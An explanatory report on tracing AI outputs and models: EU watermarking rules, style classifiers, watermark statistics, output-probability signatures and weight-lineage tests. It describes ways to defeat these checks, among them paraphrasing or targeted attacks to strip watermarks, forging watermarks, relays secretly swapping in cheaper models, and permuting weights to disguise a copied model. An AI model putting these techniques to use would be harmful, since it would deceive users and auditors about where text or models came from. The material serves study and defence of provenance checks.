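The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated outputs now applies to every generative system on the EU market, because the grace period for older systems, created by an EU regulation amending the Act, ended on 2 December 2026. A provider that fails to mark its outputs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

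The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, exempts only very short text from its general call for watermarks. Fingerprinting and logging are optional under the code and are not sufficient on their own. The first draft had required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

Providers that keep a register must limit it to outputs, delete entries once they have served their purpose, and let users control what the system logs and for how long. These privacy protections are reasonable, but they make a register less useful against deliberate misuse, since a user with something to hide could presumably opt out of logging.

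The code also requires providers to test their marks against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and to assess deliberate attempts to remove or copy the marks. But it sets no minimum success rate, and companies can use their own tests until regulators endorse common ones. Two providers could therefore both report compliance while offering very different levels of protection.

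Signatories to the code must let people check whether content came from their systems, normally free of charge. They can publish a specification for the detector, release it as software or run it as an online service. The first two options let attackers test their attacks on their own computers, and even an online service gives them results to learn from. The code encourages limits on the number of queries, but guarantees unlimited free access to journalists, researchers and civil society groups, among others. For text watermarks, which the code treats as less reliable, providers may restrict access to verified experts.

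Its drafters were more cautious about passive detection. They concluded that forensic methods, which look for traces of generation rather than a mark, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Providers may offer these methods as an extra and restrict the results to experts.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a newsroom doesn't have to try every company's detector. They could put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, adopt a standard way to query different detectors, or use a shared detection service.

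The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but the amending regulation notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law. A provider whose watermark proved easy to remove or forge could still have to show that it had done what was technically feasible.

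## Can text be traced to the model that wrote it or to models trained on it?

Any evidence of where plain text came from has to be in its words and layout. An investigator can look for a model's stylistic habits or for a watermark that the provider built into the model's word choices. Another model trained on the text can pick up both, so they are the main evidence of distillation.

### Recognising a model by its style

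Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each and used 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

To find out where the signal was, the researchers removed different kinds of information from the responses and trained a new classifier each time.

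| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is usually enough to identify the source model. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Claude also used very common words like "the" and "and" less than the other models. ChatGPT often used headings and put key points in bold, while Claude tended to use plain lists.

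The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The researchers trained a new classifier on paraphrased responses, so the result shows only that a paraphrase still contains information about its source, including what the chatbot talked about. A classifier trained on ordinary responses might do much worse on paraphrases. The researchers also didn't instruct the paraphrasing model to hide the source.

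Closely related models are harder to tell apart. On four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the classifier scored 59.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Like other closed-world classifiers, it can only attribute text to models in its training data. When the researchers left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

Style classifiers also go out of date quickly. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained several on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families, then tested them on the newer versions. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' design fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and to 65.3% when the subject matter also changed.

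Ko and colleagues' own method adapts a language model separately to each family's writing. It attributes a text to the family whose adapted model assigns it the highest probability, and limits how much any single token can affect the result. This raised accuracy to 84.3% on newer versions, but only to 74.3% when the subject also changed, even though the true family was always among the five candidates in that test.

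### When a model continues another's conversation

A model's style also depends on the text it has just processed. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation from another model starts to write like it. This could help dishonest relays (companies that resell access to chatbots, often at a discount) hide a switch from the expensive model the customer is paying for to a cheaper one after the first few turns. Later turns cost the most because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the cost by 52% to 61%.

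Tian built the conversations from 200 opening requests, with the user's later messages written in advance. A classifier then judged whether the fifth reply came from the claimed model, with a threshold meant to reject about 5% of genuine replies. The table shows how often the classifier detected the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | In the substitute's own conversation | After a switch | After a switch, with retraining |
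|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | not reported |

Retraining the classifier on switched conversations helped most with DeepSeek. It made no difference for MiniMax, which was not in the training data, so an auditor would have to guess in advance which substitute a relay might use. Retraining also helped much less when the relay claimed to be selling GPT-6.1 Sol.

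Across ten pairs of models, the switch raised the classifier's log-odds for the claimed model by 6.52 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by nearly 700. To find the cause, Tian had another model restate the earlier turns in its own words, and much of the effect disappeared. When the restatement imitated a third model's style, the substitute's replies moved towards that third model. Direct copying explains very little of the effect, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier turns.

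Text can be misattributed, much as if it were forged, without anyone intending it. Someone who drafts half an essay with one chatbot and finishes it with another could easily end up with text that a classifier attributes to the wrong chatbot.

An auditor can try to avoid the problem by asking questions that models answer in characteristic ways. For example, models are bad at choosing random numbers, and each picks certain numbers too often. Random-number questions exposed every substitute in Tian's tests, even after a switch. But a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers too. Asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of cases, but after a long conversation it chose 7 in 77%.

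An auditor who set the threshold using fresh conversations would therefore accuse honest relays, flagging the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. A standard statistical test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model did even worse, rejecting each of nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of trials.

Many of these questions are also easy to recognise, so a relay could answer them with the genuine model. Questions about obscure facts were harder to spot, and a test using them, with a suitable threshold, flagged 97% of substitutes and only 3% of honest sessions. But the auditor needs enough facts on which the genuine model answers consistently, and Tian could not find enough for one of the models.

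### The Lineup test

Tian's solution, called Lineup, compares replies to the same conversation:

1. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the full conversation to the official model four times.
2. A classifier scores how typical each of the four replies, and the relay's reply, is of the claimed model.
3. The auditor ranks the relay's reply among the five.
4. After several turns, the auditor combines the ranks into a single test.

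If the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same model and follow the same history, so the relay's reply has a one-in-five chance of being the least typical. The chance of this happening four times in a row is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. A poor classifier will miss more substitutes, but it won't cause more false accusations.

The test can detect at most 25% of substitutes from a single turn, given four official replies and a false positive rate of 5%. After four turns, Lineup detected 81% of 240 substituted sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest ones. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

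As with image generators, an auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating the test. On average, an honest relay would fail fewer than one session in ten, while a relay that always switched models would fail about eight.

Lineup's main advantage is that it controls false positives without needing conversations with the genuine model to set a threshold. When Tian set an ordinary classifier's threshold using recent, comparable conversations with the genuine model, the classifier detected 77% of the same substituted sessions, but auditors rarely have such conversations.

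The official replies must also be recent. When Tian collected them two to four days late in an earlier run, Lineup flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Detection also fell to about 35%, even after eight turns, when the relay replaced only a quarter of the later replies. In a test on open models, detection fell from 90% to 78% when the relay knew the scoring method and chose its most convincing reply from eight candidates. Tian tested chat, but relays are most often used for coding agents that run tools.

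Because Lineup needs the original conversation and access to the claimed model, it can check a provider's claim but can't identify the source of an anonymous essay.

### Counting favoured words

A provider can create stronger evidence by adding a watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential scheme called KGW. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into two lists, then makes the tokens on one list, the favoured tokens, slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many favoured tokens a text contains.

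Suppose that half the vocabulary is favoured at each step and that a passage has 200 tokens, of which 130 are favoured.

- Expected without a watermark: 0.5 × 200 = 100 favoured tokens
- Observed: 130, or 65%
- Standard deviation: √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 7.07
- Test statistic: *z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

An unmarked passage would contain at least 130 favoured tokens only about once in 70,000 times. In general, if *G* of *T* tokens are favoured and the expected share is γ:

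*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

Suppose someone rewrites enough of the passage that only half of its tokens still carry the signal. The expected count falls to 115 and *z* to about 2.1, a score that about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach. With this weaker signal, the detector would need 800 tokens to get back to 4.24. Paraphrasing can also weaken the signal more than the number of changed words suggests, because each list of favoured tokens depends on the tokens before it.

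Google's SynthID-Text draws a set of candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities, scores them with a secret key, and picks one through a knockout tournament. The resulting text has unusually high scores, but each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is the same as it would be without the watermark.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A match indicates that Claude was probably involved, but it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and it contains no information about the user. The signal is weak in short passages, and in facts and code, where often only one token is right. Some of the watermark usually survives light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that by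 November 2026 much of Claude's text carried the watermark, but most people had no way to test for it.

Accidental matches seem easy to control. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's watermark on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rate never exceeded the intended level. The detector found 63.3% of marked answers across five languages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. So a match was strong evidence, but the detector missed more than a third of marked answers even when no one had tried to remove the watermark.

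### Forging a text watermark

Low false positive rates don't rule out deliberate forgery, which *MarkSec* (2026) calls spoofing. How often forgery succeeds depends heavily on the watermarking scheme. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), a small model trained on 100 pairs of texts forged one watermark 62.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples. *StealthInk* (2025) reports that its detector accepted 29% of forgeries in one test, with a false positive rate below 10%. That threshold is lenient, and a stricter one should accept fewer forgeries. The defence in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reduced forgery success for all four text watermarks it was tested on.

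A forger may be able to edit genuine watermarked text to make it harmful, without having to imitate the watermark. *DualGuard* (2025) found that such edits changed the text about as much as an ordinary paraphrase did. A watermark that survives paraphrasing will therefore often survive malicious editing too, making the provider appear responsible for words its model never produced.

### Signatures in output probabilities

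A model's output probabilities contain much more information than the text alone. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a model can be identified from these probabilities at a single generation step, without a watermark.

Near the end of its calculation, a typical language model rescales its internal list of *d* numbers to a fixed length. We can think of the result as a point on a sphere in *d* dimensions. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a hyperellipsoid). If *x* is the point on the sphere, the output is:

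*y* = *W*(*s* ⊙ *x* + *b*)

Here *s* multiplies each coordinate separately, *b* shifts the result and the matrix *W* converts it into one score per token. All three are fixed parts of the model, so every output lies on the same ellipse. A verifier checks an output by reversing the transformation and testing whether the resulting point has the right length.

In tests on four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test could even distinguish the final version of one model from a version saved slightly earlier in training.

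To run this check, the verifier needs the log-probabilities of many possible next tokens, not just the one the model chose. They also need the parameters of the ellipse, but not the prompt or the rest of the weights. Text copied from a chat window doesn't include log-probabilities, so the method can't identify its source. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

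"Forgery-resistant" means it would be very expensive for someone without the model's weights to produce new log-probabilities on its ellipse. The only known way is to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs, which takes about 34 million outputs for a model with *d* = 8,192. The researchers estimated the query cost at about $1,000 for one of OpenAI's smallest models, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.

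Calculating the ellipse is harder still. The time grows with *d*⁶, so doubling *d* multiplies it by 64. The researchers extrapolated from small models and estimated that the calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warn that the estimate is rough.

This is much weaker than cryptographic security because the difficulty of forgery grows only polynomially with the size of the model, whereas each extra bit in a good cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. Finlayson and colleagues also can't rule out an undiscovered shortcut. An attacker could reuse genuine log-probabilities from several responses to assemble a false response, although inconsistencies between them might reveal the forgery.

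Anyone can forge an open model's signature, because they can calculate the ellipse from the published weights. For closed models, the researchers suggest that providers share the ellipse with a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful output. But that party could also forge outputs. The signature is also easy to remove, because changing the model's weights or output probabilities breaks the match.

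### Detecting distillation

Many providers forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and some have accused rivals of doing so. Comparing weights can't show whether this happened, because training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, doesn't copy its weights. The evidence has to come from how the suspected model behaves.

Student models inherit style from the models whose text they are trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ko and colleagues tested six public models whose developers had named GPT, Claude or Gemini as the teacher. For each model, their method attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of its texts to the named teacher's family.

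They also tested models with no reported teacher. The method attributed 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. It could only choose among three families or reject a text, and it rejected about 70% of texts from two older, smaller models but almost none from the newer ones. The resemblance is probably real, but it doesn't prove distillation, and the researchers don't assume that distillation occurred. The newer models could have picked up the resemblance from chatbot text on the internet.

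Resemblance between two models' text also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their classifier's training data, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4, a later Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text.

A watermark is better evidence because it depends on a secret key. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable trace of it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that this could happen even when the trained model differed in size and tokenizer from the model that wrote the text.

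Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured how much watermarked text a model must train on before that training can be detected. They used a Llama 2 chat model to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. The *p*-value here is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the student had never trained on watermarked text.

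| What the owner can examine | Owner kept the outputs used for training | Owner doesn't know which outputs were used |
|---|---|---|
| The student's token probabilities | *p* < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | *p* < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data |
| Only the student's text | *p* < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | *p* < 10⁻⁵ needs at least 10% marked data |

The signal is so faint that the text-only test required around 10,000 queries. The statistics are also easy to get wrong, because a student model may copy marked phrases from the prompt or repeat the same phrase many times, and a naive test counts each occurrence as new evidence. Without a correction for this, the text-only test gave *p*-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. The correction eliminated these false alarms.

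Even a correct positive result shows only that the student trained on marked text, not that its developer meant to copy the teacher. A developer may have paid people to write training examples without knowing that some of them used a chatbot.

In the more recent *TextSeal* paper, Sander and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 2,000 mathematical solutions from a larger teacher. They detected all three watermarks they tried in the student, including SynthID-Text, and the *p*-value for their own was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. But all the training solutions were watermarked, and the researchers had both the solutions and full access to the student. An owner investigating a competitor's closed model would usually have neither.

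Pan and colleagues tested this harder case by examining only students' responses to unrelated prompts. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, they detected it easily. When it depended on two, they could detect KGW in a million tokens of student text, but not SynthID-Text. When it depended on three, they could detect neither. Any particular sequence of three tokens appears less often in the training data than a single token, so a student has less chance to learn which token the watermark favours next. *TextSeal*'s watermarks also depended on three preceding tokens, so its much stronger results are probably due to better access.

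Mixing in unmarked data weakens the signal, as the 2024 results show, and so does later training. In one of the 2024 experiments, 10% of the student's training data was marked, and a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the *p*-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still very strong evidence, but the researchers had access to the student's probabilities. Pan and colleagues report that watermarks from several teachers can interfere with one another.

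Deliberate removal works much better. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing of the training data weakened strong inherited watermarks and eliminated weak ones. Two targeted attacks removed the watermark in every setting tested, and one of them left the student model performing about as well as an unaltered one. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a competitor who expected to be tested did not train on the watermarked text.

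Newer methods try to make the inherited signal stronger. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the student to predict which tokens will leave the most detectable trace after training. For the same loss of text quality, their method gave stronger detection than earlier ones, even without knowledge of the student's design. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) passes on a watermark through the teacher's scores of the student's answers, without giving the student any of the teacher's text. The watermark was still detectable after further training, but targeted removal weakened it more.

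Forgers can also exploit the way a model trained on watermarked text inherits the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) used such a model to imitate the teacher's watermark, so that the detector would attribute the imitator's text to the teacher. Inheritance can therefore make a watermark less reliable as evidence of which model wrote a text, even though it helps owners detect distillation.

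## Can weights show that one model was derived from another?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them directly for signs of copying. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights almost identical to its parent's. Anyone can make this comparison for open models, whose developers publish the weights. If a company runs the suspect model only on its own servers, the investigator needs its cooperation or a court order to get the weights.

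The simplest method is to treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of seven billion numbers centred on zero, it would typically be within about 0.00001 of zero. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA kept a high similarity to it, while independently trained models scored almost zero.

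Comparing the two models' lists of weights works well if nobody has tried to hide the copying. But a copier can rearrange the weights so that the lists look unrelated, without changing what the model does.

### One model, many sets of weights

Much of a language model consists of hidden units, each of which combines its inputs using one set of weights and passes on the result using another. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden units:

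- Unit 1 = max(0, 3*a* − *b*)
- Unit 2 = max(0, *a* + 2*b*)
- Output = 2 × unit 1 − unit 2

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the units equal 5 and 4, and the output is 6. The output stays the same if we swap the two units along with the weights that lead out of them, or if we double the weights into a unit and halve the weight out of it.

| | Original | Units swapped | Units swapped, second one rescaled |
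|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into first unit | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Weights into second unit | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 6, −2 |
| Weights to output | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Output for *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cosine similarity to original | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

All three networks give the same output for any given input, but their cosine similarities suggest they are unrelated. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits.

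To recognize the disguised network, we can calculate a quantity that these changes don't affect. For each input, we multiply its weight into each unit by the weight out of that unit, then add the products. For *a*, the original network gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, the swapped one gives 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 5, and the rescaled one gives 1 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = 5. For *b*, all three give −4.

### HuRef's invariant products

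HuRef applies this idea to whole matrices of weights. A language model's attention layers determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, using a query matrix and a key matrix that always act together. A copier can multiply one by any invertible matrix *C* and the other by its inverse, and the effects cancel. The copier can also use a permutation matrix *P* to reorder the numbers that represent each token, then adjust the next matrices to compensate.

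Let *X* hold the numbers for a selection of tokens, and let *Q* and *K* be the query and key matrices. After both changes, *X* becomes *XP*, *Q* becomes *P*ᵀ*QC* and *K*ᵀ becomes *C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*P*. Multiplying everything together gives:

(*XP*)(*P*ᵀ*QC*)(*C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*P*)(*P*ᵀ*X*ᵀ) = *XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ

The matrices the copier added cancel out of the product, because *PP*ᵀ and *CC*⁻¹ each equal the identity matrix. HuRef calculates three such products and compares them between models by cosine similarity.

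The comparison requires both models' weights. Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep theirs private convert the matrix products into a picture of a dog and provide a cryptographic proof that they did so honestly. Models with the same ancestor should produce similar pictures. In a test, 72 people matched the pictures with 94.74% accuracy. But the image generator sometimes produced similar dogs for unrelated models, so the picture is weaker evidence than the products.

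HuRef uses the scores between independently trained models as its reference distribution and doesn't calculate the probability of a coincidence. The researchers compared 28 such models, giving 378 pairs, which is a large sample by the standards of this field.

### REEF's comparison of activations

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' activations, the numbers their layers compute as they process a prompt. An investigator needs to run both models and read these numbers, but doesn't need to match individual weights.

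REEF gives both models the same 200 prompts. For each model, it builds a 200 × 200 table of how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, then measures how well the two tables agree. If *K* and *L* are the tables, the score is:

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. Reordering hidden units doesn't affect the tables, and the two models can be of different sizes.

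In the original results, models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.96 on average across layers, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma scored above 0.99 even after a further 700 billion tokens of training.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested REEF on 672 pairs of unrelated models, and every pair was a false positive, scoring above the paper's match threshold of 0.5. This is partly because the score is biased upward when there are far more activations than prompts. With 200 prompts and 8,192 activations, even two sets of random numbers score 0.976. Correcting the bias lowers that to 0.001, but in a smaller test with 14 real models, unrelated pairs still averaged 0.65 after the correction.

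It isn't clear why the original study found so much lower scores for unrelated models, though it tested fewer models and mostly older ones. Zhang and colleagues also counted scores of 0.67 and 0.62 as successes when they compared a merged model called FuseLLM with two of its sources. FuseLLM is a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate those sources' output probabilities, a form of distillation. Unrelated models in the later study had similar scores, so these two scores may reflect only background resemblance.

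### A test of independence

With HuRef or REEF, the investigator has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such thresholds have no rigorous statistical guarantee. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a *p*-value for the hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights.

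Their method uses the freedom to reorder hidden units. Standard training treats all the units in a layer alike, so if the random starting weights had been in a different order, training would have produced the same model in that order. A shuffled copy of model A is therefore just as likely as A itself. The test works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random *T* times, and measure each shuffled copy's similarity to B.
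3. Count how many copies are at least as similar to B as the original was.

Ignoring ties, the *p*-value is:

*p* = (1 + count) / (1 + *T*)

If B is independent of A, it is no more likely to match A's original unit order than a shuffled one. If B was fine-tuned from A, its units are still in A's order, so shuffling A's units destroys the similarity. The shuffled copies supply the reference distribution, so the investigator doesn't need a collection of unrelated models.

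With 99 shuffles, *p* can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with its closest match in B and tests whether the matched units are in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs. The faster version gave every related pair a *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, including those with Llemma.

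Such a small *p*-value means that the resemblance would be practically impossible if the two models had started from independent random weights. It is not the probability that the accused developer is innocent. It also doesn't show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether any copying broke a licence.

The test also depends on a narrow meaning of "independent". A model distilled from another's outputs counts as independent if it started from its own random weights. Two developers who ran the same code with the same random seed could start from identical weights, and the test could then correctly find dependence even though neither had copied a trained model. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting weights leave a persistent identity in a model, so a shared starting point is worth considering when two developers used the same public training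 code.

The mathematical guarantee requires assumptions about how A was trained but none about B, so an owner who knows how A was trained can rely on a small *p*-value without trusting B's developer. A large *p*-value is much less informative, because a copier can defeat the test by shuffling B's units.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand shuffling. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", which have to stay together. The investigator matches the two models' units using the gate activations, matches them again using the up activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The result behaved like a *p*-value in practice, though it is not a true one. Its values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated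 pairs and were close to zero for all the related pairs.

This test can also compare individual layers. Meta had disclosed that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept. Such partial copying could be hard to see in a single score for the whole model.

### Error rates of newer methods

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to undo a copier's changes before comparing the weights. It uses the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) to work out how the copier may have reordered the model's internal coordinates or flipped their signs. It then compares the query and key matrices with a bias-corrected version of REEF's similarity measure, which rotations don't affect.

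In a test on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, AWM scored every related pair higher than every unrelated pair. The related models included pruned ones and some with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. HuRef scored a randomly chosen related pair higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one 95.7% of the time, and REEF did so 77.8% of the time.

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how activations change from one layer to the next. If *h*ₗ is the list of activations that enters layer *l*, the main quantity is the size of the change relative to the size of the input:

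*ρ*ₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖

Two further measures record how *ρ* changes between neighbouring layers and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering the activations doesn't affect them. The owner keeps the 200 test prompts secret.

The table shows Tang and colleagues' results for five methods at a threshold of 0.5. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models' attention changes between paired prompts. The cosine comparison excludes quantised models because their weights, which are stored at lower precision, are in an incompatible format.

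| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Weights in their original order | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 100% | 100% |

The fixed threshold puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher threshold might have separated them much better. REEF's averages were closer together, at 0.89 and 0.73.

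The next table shows the range of scores between derived models and their parents after particular changes.

| Change | Comparisons | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on up to 1.8 billion tokens | 3 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Further training on 13–700 billion tokens | 3 | 0.02–0.46 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruning | 6 | 0.29–0.57 | 0.42–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88–1.00 |
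| Quantisation | 3 | 0.01–1.00 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Merging | 3 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.81 |

HuRef missed all three models with extensive further training, five of the six pruned models and one of the three quantised models. The raw weights of the extensively trained models had cosine similarities of between 0.51 and 0.93 with those of their base models, so the matrix products that HuRef compares were more sensitive to training than the raw weights. This is probably because multiplying several matrices compounds the changes in each.

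REEF's scores for quantised models are weaker evidence of copying than they appear, because unrelated pairs score 0.73 on average. A score of 0.73 is therefore no evidence of copying, even when the model is a genuine copy.

The merging results also don't show whether any of the methods can identify the particular models that went into a merger. All three comparisons involve the same merged model and its three parents, which are all fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so a high score may reflect their common ancestor.

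### How low a false positive rate can these tests show?

A method that makes no false accusations in a small test may still make many in wider use. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

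AWM's 90 unrelated pairs can therefore rule out only false positive rates above about 3.3%. The paper also reports perfect detection at a 1% false positive rate, but 90 pairs are too few to measure that rate, since 1% of 90 is less than one pair.

TrFP's 672 unrelated pairs aren't independent, because they come from seven model families, each represented by many similar versions. If we treat the pairs as independent, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.4%. If we instead count each of the 21 pairs of families once, the limit rises to 13%. The appropriate limit is somewhere in between.

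Other tests are even smaller. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports perfect scores for both its own method and an adapted version of HuRef on 29 pairs, which suggests that the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods. The paper also lists accidental matches in large registries as a problem that needs further study. One of *AttnDiff*'s experiments used just eight unrelated models.

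As with image registries, these limits matter most in a large search. At a false-match rate of 0.4%, 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 400 false matches. Zhu and colleagues' original test avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from how models are trained rather than from a sample of unrelated models. Their shuffle-resistant test is still limited in this way, since the evidence that its result behaves like a *p*-value comes from those 141 pairs.

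### Similarity without copying

Unrelated models make a poor control group, even in large numbers, if they have little in common with the suspect model. Competing developers often use nearly the same architecture, train on much of the same web text and follow the same published recipes. They may also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An investigator has to find out how much resemblance these similarities produce when neither model was derived from the other.

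To separate the effects of architecture and training, Tang and colleagues compared the activations of seven unrelated models across all layers, using the bias-corrected measure. The average similarity was 0.69. It fell to 0.46 when they kept the architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers. So architecture accounts for much of the resemblance, and training adds more. The most similar pair, at 0.80, were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which presumably had much the same training data.

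Weights are less prone to this problem than activations, because two networks can learn to treat the same prompts as similar while storing what they have learned in completely different weights. But summary statistics of weights can still coincide. Zeng and colleagues warn in the AWM paper that comparing only how widely each attention matrix's weights vary may produce false positives. The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model was based on this kind of evidence.

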